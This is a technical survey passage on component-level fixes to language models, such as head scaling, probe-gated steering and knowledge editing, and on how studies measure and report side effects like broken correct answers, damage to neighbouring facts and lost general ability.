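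A rule can also determine which tokens to steer. Herbster and colleagues tested a method that leaves a token's state alone if it is already on the honest side of a boundary, and otherwise pushes it in proportion to how far it falls short. Of the methods they tested, this one preserved general ability best. A variant that moves every failing token to one fixed target reduced Llama's general ability when they steered it towards honesty.

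A fix may lose little of its benefit when it acts only briefly. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that changes how a model chooses tokens, without changing its components, when a probe predicts a medical error. The method fully repaired 12.58% of the erroneous answers with no limit on its duration and 11.72% when limited to 64 tokens. The limited version also used a stronger setting, which may have partly made up for the shorter duration. Both versions risk altering answers that were already safe.

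Scaling a head only at the last token still changes the answer to the Brazil question, because every question has a last token. To confine a change to particular facts, the researcher needs a way to tell the questions apart.

### Acting only when a detector predicts an error

A detector is usually a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden state whether its answer will be wrong. Researchers call it gating when the fix runs only if the detector predicts an error. For example, *COMPASS* (2025) describes a design that makes selected attention heads attend more to a supplied text only when the predicted risk of hallucination is high, and only at the last token position.

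In the earlier example, the model gets 3,000 of 10,000 questions wrong, and the fix repairs 20% of the wrong answers but breaks 10% of the right ones, for a net loss of 100 correct answers. If the fix acts only when a detector fires, and the detector fires on 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, the fix reaches 2,400 wrong answers and 700 right ones. It then repairs 480 and breaks 70, for a net gain of 410.

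*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), which studies a system that flags and regenerates doubtful chemistry claims, gives the general rule. In the notation used here for accuracy $a$, it is

$$\text{net gain in accuracy} = (1-a)\,d\,r_d - a\,f\,b_d$$

Here $d$ is the share of wrong answers the detector flags, $f$ is the share of right answers it flags, and $r_d$ and $b_d$ are the repair and break rates among flagged answers. The rule is exact, but the figure of 410 is approximate because it uses the repair and break rates for all questions, which assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent of the fix's effect.

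The four percentages don't guarantee that. The fix breaks 700 right answers when applied everywhere, and the detector fires on 700 right answers. If these were the same 700, and the 600 errors the detector misses were the 600 the fix could repair, the gated fix would repair nothing and break 700. If the detector instead caught all 600 repairable errors and fired on none of the answers the fix breaks, the gated fix would repair 600 and break none. The net change could be anything from −700 to +600.

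Scaling a component most easily flips right answers that have a small lead. A detector that has learned to recognise uncertainty will tend to fire on those answers too, so the fix will probably be applied to the right answers it can most easily break. The table shows an invented split that keeps all the original percentages. A "close" question is one where the right answer and its strongest rival have similar logits.

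| Questions | Number | Detector fires on | Fix changes | Result with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, close | 1,000 | 900 | 50% | 450 repaired |
| Wrong, not close | 2,000 | 1,500 | 5% | 75 repaired |
| Right, close | 1,000 | 500 | 40% | 200 broken |
| Right, not close | 6,000 | 200 | 5% | 10 broken |

The fix now breaks 210 answers instead of 70. It also repairs 525 instead of 480, because close errors in this split are easier to detect and repair. The net gain falls to 315.

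*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) provides the best evidence that false alarms can do harm. It studies models that must decide whether to call a tool, ask for more information, answer directly or decline. A probe predicts which type of error the model is making and triggers a steering vector for that type. In Phi-3.5-mini, the probe triggered steering on 200 wrong decisions and 93 right ones. Steering corrected 107 of the wrong decisions, changed 46 to a different wrong decision, and made 52 of the 93 right ones wrong.

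This is a net gain of 55, but the vector broke 56% of the flagged right decisions and repaired only 54% of the flagged wrong ones. Making the detector stricter didn't help, since the vector still broke more than half of the right decisions at a confidence threshold of 0.9. Li and Li attribute the damage to overlap between the model's internal states for prompts that lack necessary information and for prompts that contain it. A right decision that resembles an error gets the correction for that error.

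At a break rate of 56%, the fix in the example would break about 391 of the 700 flagged right answers, and the net gain would shrink from 410 to about 89. The Phi result shows that a fix can break a moderate share of right decisions overall (52 of 264) but a much larger share of those it is applied to. It doesn't strictly disprove independence, because the vector might also have broken half of the right decisions the probe didn't flag, had it been applied to them.

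In some designs, a fix applied to a correct answer always pushes the model away from it. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe reads from the hidden state which items in a prompt belong together. If its reading differs from the model's answer, the method pushes the state towards the probe's reading. When the model was right, the probe's reading is wrong, so the push is in the wrong direction.

The nearest thing to a gated component-level fix comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*. They had models solve maths problems and then state whether they were confident. A probe estimates the probability $p$ that a confident answer is wrong, and the method multiplies the output of each chosen head by

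$$1 + (\alpha_h - 1)\,s, \qquad s = p \text{ if } p \ge 0.5, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

A head with scaling factor $\alpha_h$ works exactly as normal when the probe doesn't fire. The factors were trained for 128 heads in Qwen3-4B, with a penalty for lowering confidence in right answers. At the token just before the confidence report, the method removed the model's confidence in 82.2% of the wrong answers it had been confident about and 10.8% of the right ones. The figures for Gemma3-4B were 52.5% and 11.6%.

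Also acting on several earlier tokens cut the damage in Qwen to 5.1%, so acting on fewer tokens isn't always safer, at least when training has tuned the factors to avoid damage. These interventions didn't correct any answers, because the method acts only after the model has written them.

The results are less encouraging for factual recall. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown" on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about entities, some of them obscure. They called an error confident if the model repeated the wrong answer in at least four of five further samples, and uncertain if it did so in at most two. Steering made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on uncertain errors but only 2 to 5 points more often on confident ones. It rarely corrected an error, even when one of the samples contained the right answer.

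Sadeghi and Becker then steered only the questions that a probe flagged. They required this version to keep at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors and at least halve the number of right answers lost to "I don't know". Only Qwen met both conditions. Selective steering protected right answers in the other models too, but steering still turned errors into abstentions and seldom into correct answers. It hardly changed confident errors, such as always answering "Kraków".

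### Is a gated fix still evidence about the component?

The detector turned a net loss of 100 answers into a net gain of 410 without any change to the component or to α. One can object that the improvement is therefore due to the detector and no longer supports the diagnosis that prompted the fix. A good detector will make almost any intervention look better. Suppose that scaling a randomly chosen component corrects 5% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones. Applied everywhere, it corrects 150 answers and breaks 350. With the detector, it corrects 120 and breaks 35, a net gain of 85 from a component that has nothing to do with the errors.

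The chemistry study supports the objection. Its system repaired 80% to 97% of the errors it flagged, but the share of errors it flagged ranged from 19% to 94%, so most of the variation in the final gain came from detection. The objection is even stronger for methods like the one in *Legible Failures*, where the probe also supplies the answer.

Detecting a hallucination does not by itself provide a way to correct it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports steering seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, along the directions that their hallucination probes had learned. The steering was tried at six strengths per model and corrected none of the hallucinated answers. The choice of direction may partly explain the failure. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests on truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for steering it in any of the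 three models. Some methods still use the same probe weights for detection and steering, including a version of the head steering in *Steering When Necessary* (2025).

A researcher can measure how much the component contributes to the success by putting other changes behind the same detector, as Li and Li did. In Phi-3.5-mini, the chosen vector had a net gain of 55, compared with 14 for a random vector of the same length and 3 for the chosen vector at the wrong layer. In three other models, none of 59 random vectors matched the chosen one. But in Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random vectors did at least as well, and in Mistral-7B the random vectors had an average gain of 29, compared with 12 for the chosen vector. A study that reported only the gated gain in either of these two models would have credited the chosen vector with an effect that random vectors could match.

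With this control, a gated fix can still show that changing the component has a specific effect on the flagged questions. It doesn't show that the component caused the errors, because a large change in one place can override a fault elsewhere. To test a diagnosis, comparing the repair rate among flagged wrong answers with the same rate for control components is more useful than measuring the net gain.

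### Fewer or finer units

*Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether editing individual neurons leaves more other facts unchanged than editing a whole MLP layer. Its method, FiNE, scores each neuron at the last token of the prompt by multiplying the neuron's activation by its projection on the answer, then trains a small change to the output weights of the top-scoring neurons. Activations at the last token can reflect the relation as well as the subject, whereas ROME uses a key taken from the subject. The table shows results for GPT-J.

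| Method | Gives the new answer | Keeps its answers to other questions | N-gram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.5% | – | 612.3 |
| Knowledge-neuron editing | 18.1% | 80.2% | 580.0 |
| ROME | 99.2% | 37.4% | 600.0 |
| FiNE | 99.8% | 84.2% | 545.7 |

FiNE more than doubled ROME's locality score and was equally successful at inserting the target fact. However, its output was more repetitive, with n-gram entropy 11% below the unedited model's, compared with 2% below for ROME. The knowledge-neuron method also preserved most other answers but failed to insert the new fact. Fewer than 1% of the locality questions in this dataset changed the subject, so the result applies to other facts about the edited subject and is little evidence about neighbouring subjects.

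Sparse autoencoder features are an even finer unit than neurons, and erasing facts through them spared more unrelated answers. *CorrSteer* (2025) steers with features whose activity correlates with right answers. On MMLU, one version repaired 697 of Gemma-2 2B's answers and broke 182, averaged over five runs. Fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but changed 2,724 answers, and its changes were about twice as likely to be harmful. But the ratio of repaired to broken answers depended heavily on the task. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, the same method repaired 51 answers and broke 40.

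A fix can also be too narrow to work. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studied a bug that appears in a model with one prompt format but not another. Replacing the outputs of any eight even-numbered attention heads in layer 10 with their outputs from the working format always corrected the bug, but replacing seven or fewer never did. Such a sharp threshold may be specific to this bug, but backup heads could cause a milder version of the same problem elsewhere.

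### Restraining attention in edited models

Part of the damage from an edit occurs in later layers, when attention heads process the edited layer's output. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used ROME to edit GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in New York. When the prompt mentioned the tower, the edited model also tended to place the Pyramids in New York. The last token now paid too much attention to the edited subject, which they call attention drift. The larger the drift, the more probable the inserted answer became on other questions (correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 in two tests). Restoring the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers cut the inserted answer's probability by 54.0% and 89.6% in those tests.

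Their remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction, adds a penalty to the objective that the editor minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \gamma \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h \in H_\ell} D_{\text{KL}}\left(A_{\ell,h}\,\|\,A^*_{\ell,h}\right)$$

Here $A_{\ell,h}$ and $A^*_{\ell,h}$ are the attention weights from the last token for head $h$ of layer $\ell$ before and after the edit, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The set $H_\ell$ contains only the heads that attend to the edited subject more after the edit than any head in that layer did before it. Penalizing only these heads worked better than penalizing all of them. The table gives the results for GPT-J.

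| Measure | Unedited | ROME | ROME with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer preferred, reworded prompt | 17.7% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Right answer preferred, neighbouring subjects | 82.4% | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| The same, with the edited fact in the prompt | 62.0% | 30.4% | 49.4% |
| Right answer preferred, other facts about the subject | 79.7% | 11.9% | 27.8% |

The penalty removed more than half of the damage that appears when the prompt repeats the edited fact, but less than a quarter of the damage to other facts about the subject. It also lowered performance on reworded prompts by about three points.

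It may be impossible to remove the drift completely without losing the edit. Holmov and colleagues found that their mask, which reverses edits by removing the excess attention, cut the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38% when applied before editing. The edits seem to work partly through the same over-attention that damages other facts. A fix that multiplies a head's attention to the subject is designed to create such drift, so it could plausibly cause similar damage to other facts about that subject, though neither study tested this.

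A gate can also act before an edit. The method that Huang and colleagues propose first works out what the edited layer should write for the new fact and for related facts that ought to change with it. It then checks whether the model would give the intended answers. If the new fact fails the check, or too many related facts do, the method rejects the edit and leaves the weights unchanged, so the error remains. The check covers only the facts that should change. To protect the others, a separate penalty limits changes to facts whose keys lie close to the keys of facts the edit should preserve.

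## How often do studies of fixes report side effects?

Of twelve sampled studies that scaled or silenced parts of a language model, nine checked for side effects at least partially. The checks found in any one study covered at most two of five areas: answers the model already had right, neighbouring subjects, unrelated facts, fluency and general ability.

### The nearest thing to an audit

No one seems to have taken a defined set of papers on component-level fixes and recorded which side effects each one measured, which would be the best way to learn how common such checks are. The closest audit is *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), which codes ten interpretability papers, on topics that include circuit discovery, probing and sparse autoencoders, for the assumptions behind their causal claims. These assumptions are what has to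 be true for an experiment on a model's parts to show what caused an output. The audit doesn't cover side effects, but its released material gives evidence and a justification for each paper, which makes it a good template.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, warns that a change meant for one behaviour can affect other tasks. One of its tables has a "Side Effect Check" column next to the main metric. Some researchers therefore already treat the check as a normal part of an intervention, but the survey doesn't show how many of them run it.

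### Twelve studies

The sample below includes studies that changed the strength of heads, neurons or whole layers in a trained model, without training new weights, and then scored its answers to factual questions or how it handled false claims. It excludes fine-tuning, knowledge editing and added steering vectors, as well as studies that silenced every layer in turn only to map where recall happens.

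Eleven of the twelve studies appear in earlier sections. In the twelfth, *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2024) set the output of one attention layer at a time to zero in four models and looked for layers whose removal made the answers more accurate.

In the table, "yes" means that the paper gives a figure, and "partly" means that it reports a narrower or informal check. "Pooled" means that one figure covers right and wrong answers together, so a reader can't tell how many right answers the change broke. "None" means that the absence of a test is confirmed, including in the appendices. A dash means that no test was found, but one could still exist in an appendix or in released code.

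| Study | Answers already right | Neighbouring subjects | Unrelated facts | Fluency | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons in BERT | pooled | partly | yes | – | – |
| Yu, Merullo and Pavlick | pooled | – | partly | partly | – |
| Ortu and colleagues | none | none | none | none | none |
| Elhelo and Geva | pooled | – | yes | – | – |
| Li, Chi and colleagues | pooled | – | – | – | – |
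| Campregher and colleagues | partly | none | none | partly | none |
| *Does Time Have Its Place?* | pooled | – | yes | – | yes |
| Chen and colleagues | pooled | – | yes | yes | – |
| Gao and colleagues | partly | – | – | – | – |
| Cavus and colleagues | pooled | – | – | – | – |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | pooled | – | yes | – | – |
| Balogh | partly | – | – | yes | – |
| **"Yes" or "partly"** | **3 of 12** | **1 of 12** | **6 of 12** | **4 of 12** | **1 of 12** |

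The "partly" entries have different explanations. The BERT study measured the effect on other subjects with the same relation when it rewrote neurons to store a new answer, but not when it silenced or doubled them. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick tested their attention-head fix on unrelated facts, but every prompt contained a false statement. Campregher and colleagues checked already correct answers only on prompts that stated those answers, and Gao and colleagues checked whether a model abandoned a right answer when the user doubted it. Balogh counted predictions gained and lost, but for the next word of ordinary text. No measurement in the first column gives a break rate on plain factual questions.

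These counts cover only twelve studies, and they are minimums because of the dashes. The sample probably makes checks look more common than they are, since a search for collateral damage is more likely to find studies that measured it. Given these limits, the claim that side effects are rarely reported looks about right for neighbouring subjects and general ability. It looks too strong for unrelated facts, which half of the studies tested in some form.

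If a study doesn't test for side effects, that is only weak evidence that there were none. Ong and colleagues found that the number of side effects from steering varied widely with the behaviour they steered. In Gemma-3 4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected only 9. Researchers therefore can't assume that a change is harmless just because a similar one was.

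### Where the reports appear

Even when researchers report a side effect, it can be hard to find. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick mention text quality in their ethics statement, where they write that they saw no substantial change "in our limited setting" but give no metric or number. Their test on unrelated facts is in a section on whether the method generalises, so they present the extra stray answers as a limit on the method's reach rather than as damage. Their introduction calls the method "surgical" because it scales a single head, a tiny share of the model's parameters, but the number of weights changed is a poor guide to how many answers change.

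Campregher and colleagues plot stray answers as a grey area. This is more informative than describing them in a sentence, but it doesn't separate nonsense from replies that only began with a different word.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how many correct answers a fix broke. Li, Chi and colleagues, who define accuracy as the number of right answers divided by the number of questions, report that disabling the third attention layer of Llama 2 7B-Chat raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 2 percent. If they mean percentage points, the net gain is about 16 of the 817 questions. The change could have repaired 16 answers and broken none, or repaired 100 and broken 84. In the second case, the gain could easily be luck. If 184 answers had flipped at random, the net change would have a standard deviation of about 14, and picking the best result from the model's 32 layers makes a lucky gain more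 likely.

Knowledge-editing papers, by contrast, routinely report a specificity score. One reason is that benchmarks such as COUNTERFACT supply the questions about neighbouring subjects, so researchers need to do little more than run them.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick also built their prompts from COUNTERFACT, as did Ortu and colleagues, so both groups had access to the same neighbours. Ortu and colleagues couldn't have used them unchanged, though, because their fix does nothing when the prompt states no answer and would have passed automatically. A useful test would put a statement about the neighbour before the question, and would include both true and false statements.

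Yu, Cao and colleagues show how easily other studies could start reporting side effects. Their hallucination study uses an evaluation scheme from knowledge editing and reports a specificity score beside every effectiveness score, for a total of 30 pairs across five methods, three models and two question sets. The study isn't in the table because their method is fine-tuning.

Research on steering is also starting to measure side effects more broadly. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) introduces 15 metrics for the intended effect, language quality, task ability, safety and reliability. It notes that AxBench, an earlier steering benchmark, checks side effects only on instruction following and fluency. On the two models tested with all 15 metrics, no steering method had a better trade-off between effect and side effects than asking for the behaviour in the prompt.

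*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) is a good example of full reporting of side effects, with all the measurements in one appendix. The main ones come from adding a vector at layer 21 of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Strength | KL divergence, chosen vector | KL divergence, random vector | Questions answered correctly from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 31.6% |
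| 10 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 31.2% to 32.4% |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 31.2% to 32.4% |
| 25 | 0.117 | 0.065 | 31.2% to 32.4% |
| 30 | 0.170 | 0.095 | 29.8% |
| 40 | 0.303 | 0.181 | 28.2% |

Measurements at several strengths show that recall holds up to 25 and then starts to fall. The appendix gives a single range for recall at strengths up to 25. At strength 20, the vector helped on 10.2% of inputs and hurt on none.

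Even this report leaves some doubt about the effect on general ability. At strength 20, accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions fell from 42.3% to 40.0%. That drop is about one standard error, so the true effect could be anything from no harm to a loss of several points.

### Does a diagnostic fix need a specificity test?

The table may have gaps partly because many of these researchers changed a component to find out what it does, not to repair the model. On this view, a fix made to test a diagnosis doesn't need to be harmless, any more than other experimental manipulations do.

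Requiring a fix to leave neighbouring facts unchanged could lead researchers to reject correct diagnoses. McGrath and colleagues point out that if a model's internal mechanisms generalise, ablating a component that matters for one input should also harm performance on similar inputs. For example, silencing a head that recalls capitals should impair recall of many capitals. If it affected only Poland's, that would be a reason to doubt that the head had anything to do with capitals in general.

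Researchers can also gather good evidence without testing other facts. Ortu and colleagues boosted two heads in GPT-2 small, which raised the share of true answers from 4.13% to about 50%. When they silenced both heads instead, the share fell to 0.65%. Together, these results are solid evidence that the heads matter for these answers. Some researchers also limit their claims explicitly. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick add in a footnote that they don't claim their head has only one job, or that no other head plays the same role.

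The opposing argument is that a fix that shifts many unrelated answers is weaker evidence that the named component caused the named error. The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{the fix corrects the error} \mid \text{the component caused it})}{P(\text{the fix corrects the error} \mid \text{it did not})}$$

A researcher can estimate how likely a fix is to work when the diagnosis is wrong by counting how often the same change corrects errors that the diagnosis doesn't cover. Suppose the fix has an 80% chance of working if the diagnosis is right, and the researcher gave the diagnosis a 5% chance of being right before the experiment. If the change corrects only 2% of the other errors, the ratio of the two probabilities is 40, and a successful fix raises the chance that the diagnosis is right to about 68%. If the change corrects 30% of the other errors, the ratio is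 2.7 and the chance rises only to about 12%. A study that tests only the target error would get the same result in both cases.

These positions are more compatible than they look because they concern different answers. Researchers can use a diagnosis to predict which answers should change. If a head recalls capitals, scaling it should change the model's answers about other capitals but not about who developed the iPhone. Damage to other capitals then supports the diagnosis, as McGrath and colleagues' reasoning implies, while changes to facts about companies count against it. This only works if the researchers write down their predictions before running the test. Otherwise they can describe any damage as part of the mechanism.

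The evidence needed also depends on the claim. "This head contributes to the answer" needs less evidence than "this head is the one that recalls capitals". *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that researchers need matched interventional tests before assigning a head a role, even if three common tests show that the head matters to the behaviour, that its output carries readable information, and that the effect of ablating it can be reversed. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar standard for autoencoder features, under which a feature is a plausible cause of a difference in outputs if ablating it reduces the difference and preserves unrelated behaviour.

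A specificity test wouldn't settle every diagnosis. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, cites Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing, a method for locating facts inside language models, doesn't predict which layer is best to edit. A change that works well and disturbs few other answers may therefore still be in a place that the tracing didn't pick out.

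Researchers who use a fix only as a diagnostic don't need it to be harmless, but they do need to measure what it changed outside the diagnosis, because the weight of their evidence depends on it. If they recommend the same fix as a repair, it must also correct more answers than it breaks.

### What a report should contain

The list below follows from those two standards. The compute estimates are for a fix aimed at 1,000 wrong answers and scored on the next token, so each question takes one run of the model. They apply when the researcher already knows which answers on the target topic were right before the fix.

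| Item | Extra runs |
|---|---|
| The exact change: α or the replacement value, the token positions, and how the researcher chose the components | 0 |
| α chosen on some questions and results reported on others | 0 |
| Repaired and broken answers counted separately, using 1,000 questions on the target topic that the model had right | 1,000 |
| 1,000 questions about neighbouring subjects, with the predicted changes | 2,000 |
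| 1,000 questions about unrelated facts | 2,000 |
| Perplexity and KL divergence on 200 passages of ordinary text | 400 |
| 1,000 MMLU questions | 2,000 |
| All of these tests, and the target errors, at two other values of α | 10,400 |
| 20 control components, each on the 1,000 target errors and the 1,000 unrelated facts | 40,000 |

Most of the items require two runs per question, one on the original model and one on the fixed model. The total is 57,800 runs, and more than two thirds of them are for the controls.

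The items that need no extra compute matter because researchers often don't state these choices. *Size-Matched Nulls* lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference inputs as choices that affect an intervention's outcome. Choosing α on one set of questions and reporting results on another prevents a fix from looking good only because the researcher tuned it to the test. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does this for steering, with settings fixed in advance and separate data for confirmation.

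The controls take the most work and are the most directly relevant to a diagnosis. As in the section on measurement, each control should change the residual stream by the same amount as the fix. *Size-Matched Nulls* takes the same approach. *How Far Can You Steer?* uses three kinds of control: vectors of the same length, vectors built from examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that cause the same KL divergence on prompts outside the target.

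Matching a control to the real intervention by length can give a different answer from matching it by divergence. In the context-grounding appendix, the chosen vector disturbed the model's predictions 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a random vector at the same strength. At strength 20 its KL divergence was 0.076, and by interpolation the random vector reaches that level at a strength of about 27. A control matched by length therefore disturbs the model less than the real intervention, which makes the intervention look more specific than it is. Matching by divergence is fairer, though finding the right strength for every control takes extra runs.

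This much computation isn't much of an obstacle for a small model. Campregher and colleagues tried nine combinations of wording at six values of α on 10,000 prompts, or 540,000 runs of GPT-2 small, about nine times the whole list. All their GPT-2 experiments took around 10 hours on one consumer graphics card, and their work on Pythia-6.9B took about 14 hours on a single data-centre GPU. The list would take far more computation on a model with 70 billion parameters, and MMLU prompts are longer than one-line factual questions.

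A researcher with limited compute could test the 20 controls on 200 target errors and 200 unrelated facts, which cuts the control runs from 40,000 to 8,000. Someone who only wants to support a diagnosis can also leave out MMLU and the ordinary text, since the controls and the unrelated facts test the claim about the component. For a proposed repair, the count of broken answers should come first. It takes 1,000 runs, and with a break rate of 10% it would be accurate to within about two percentage points.
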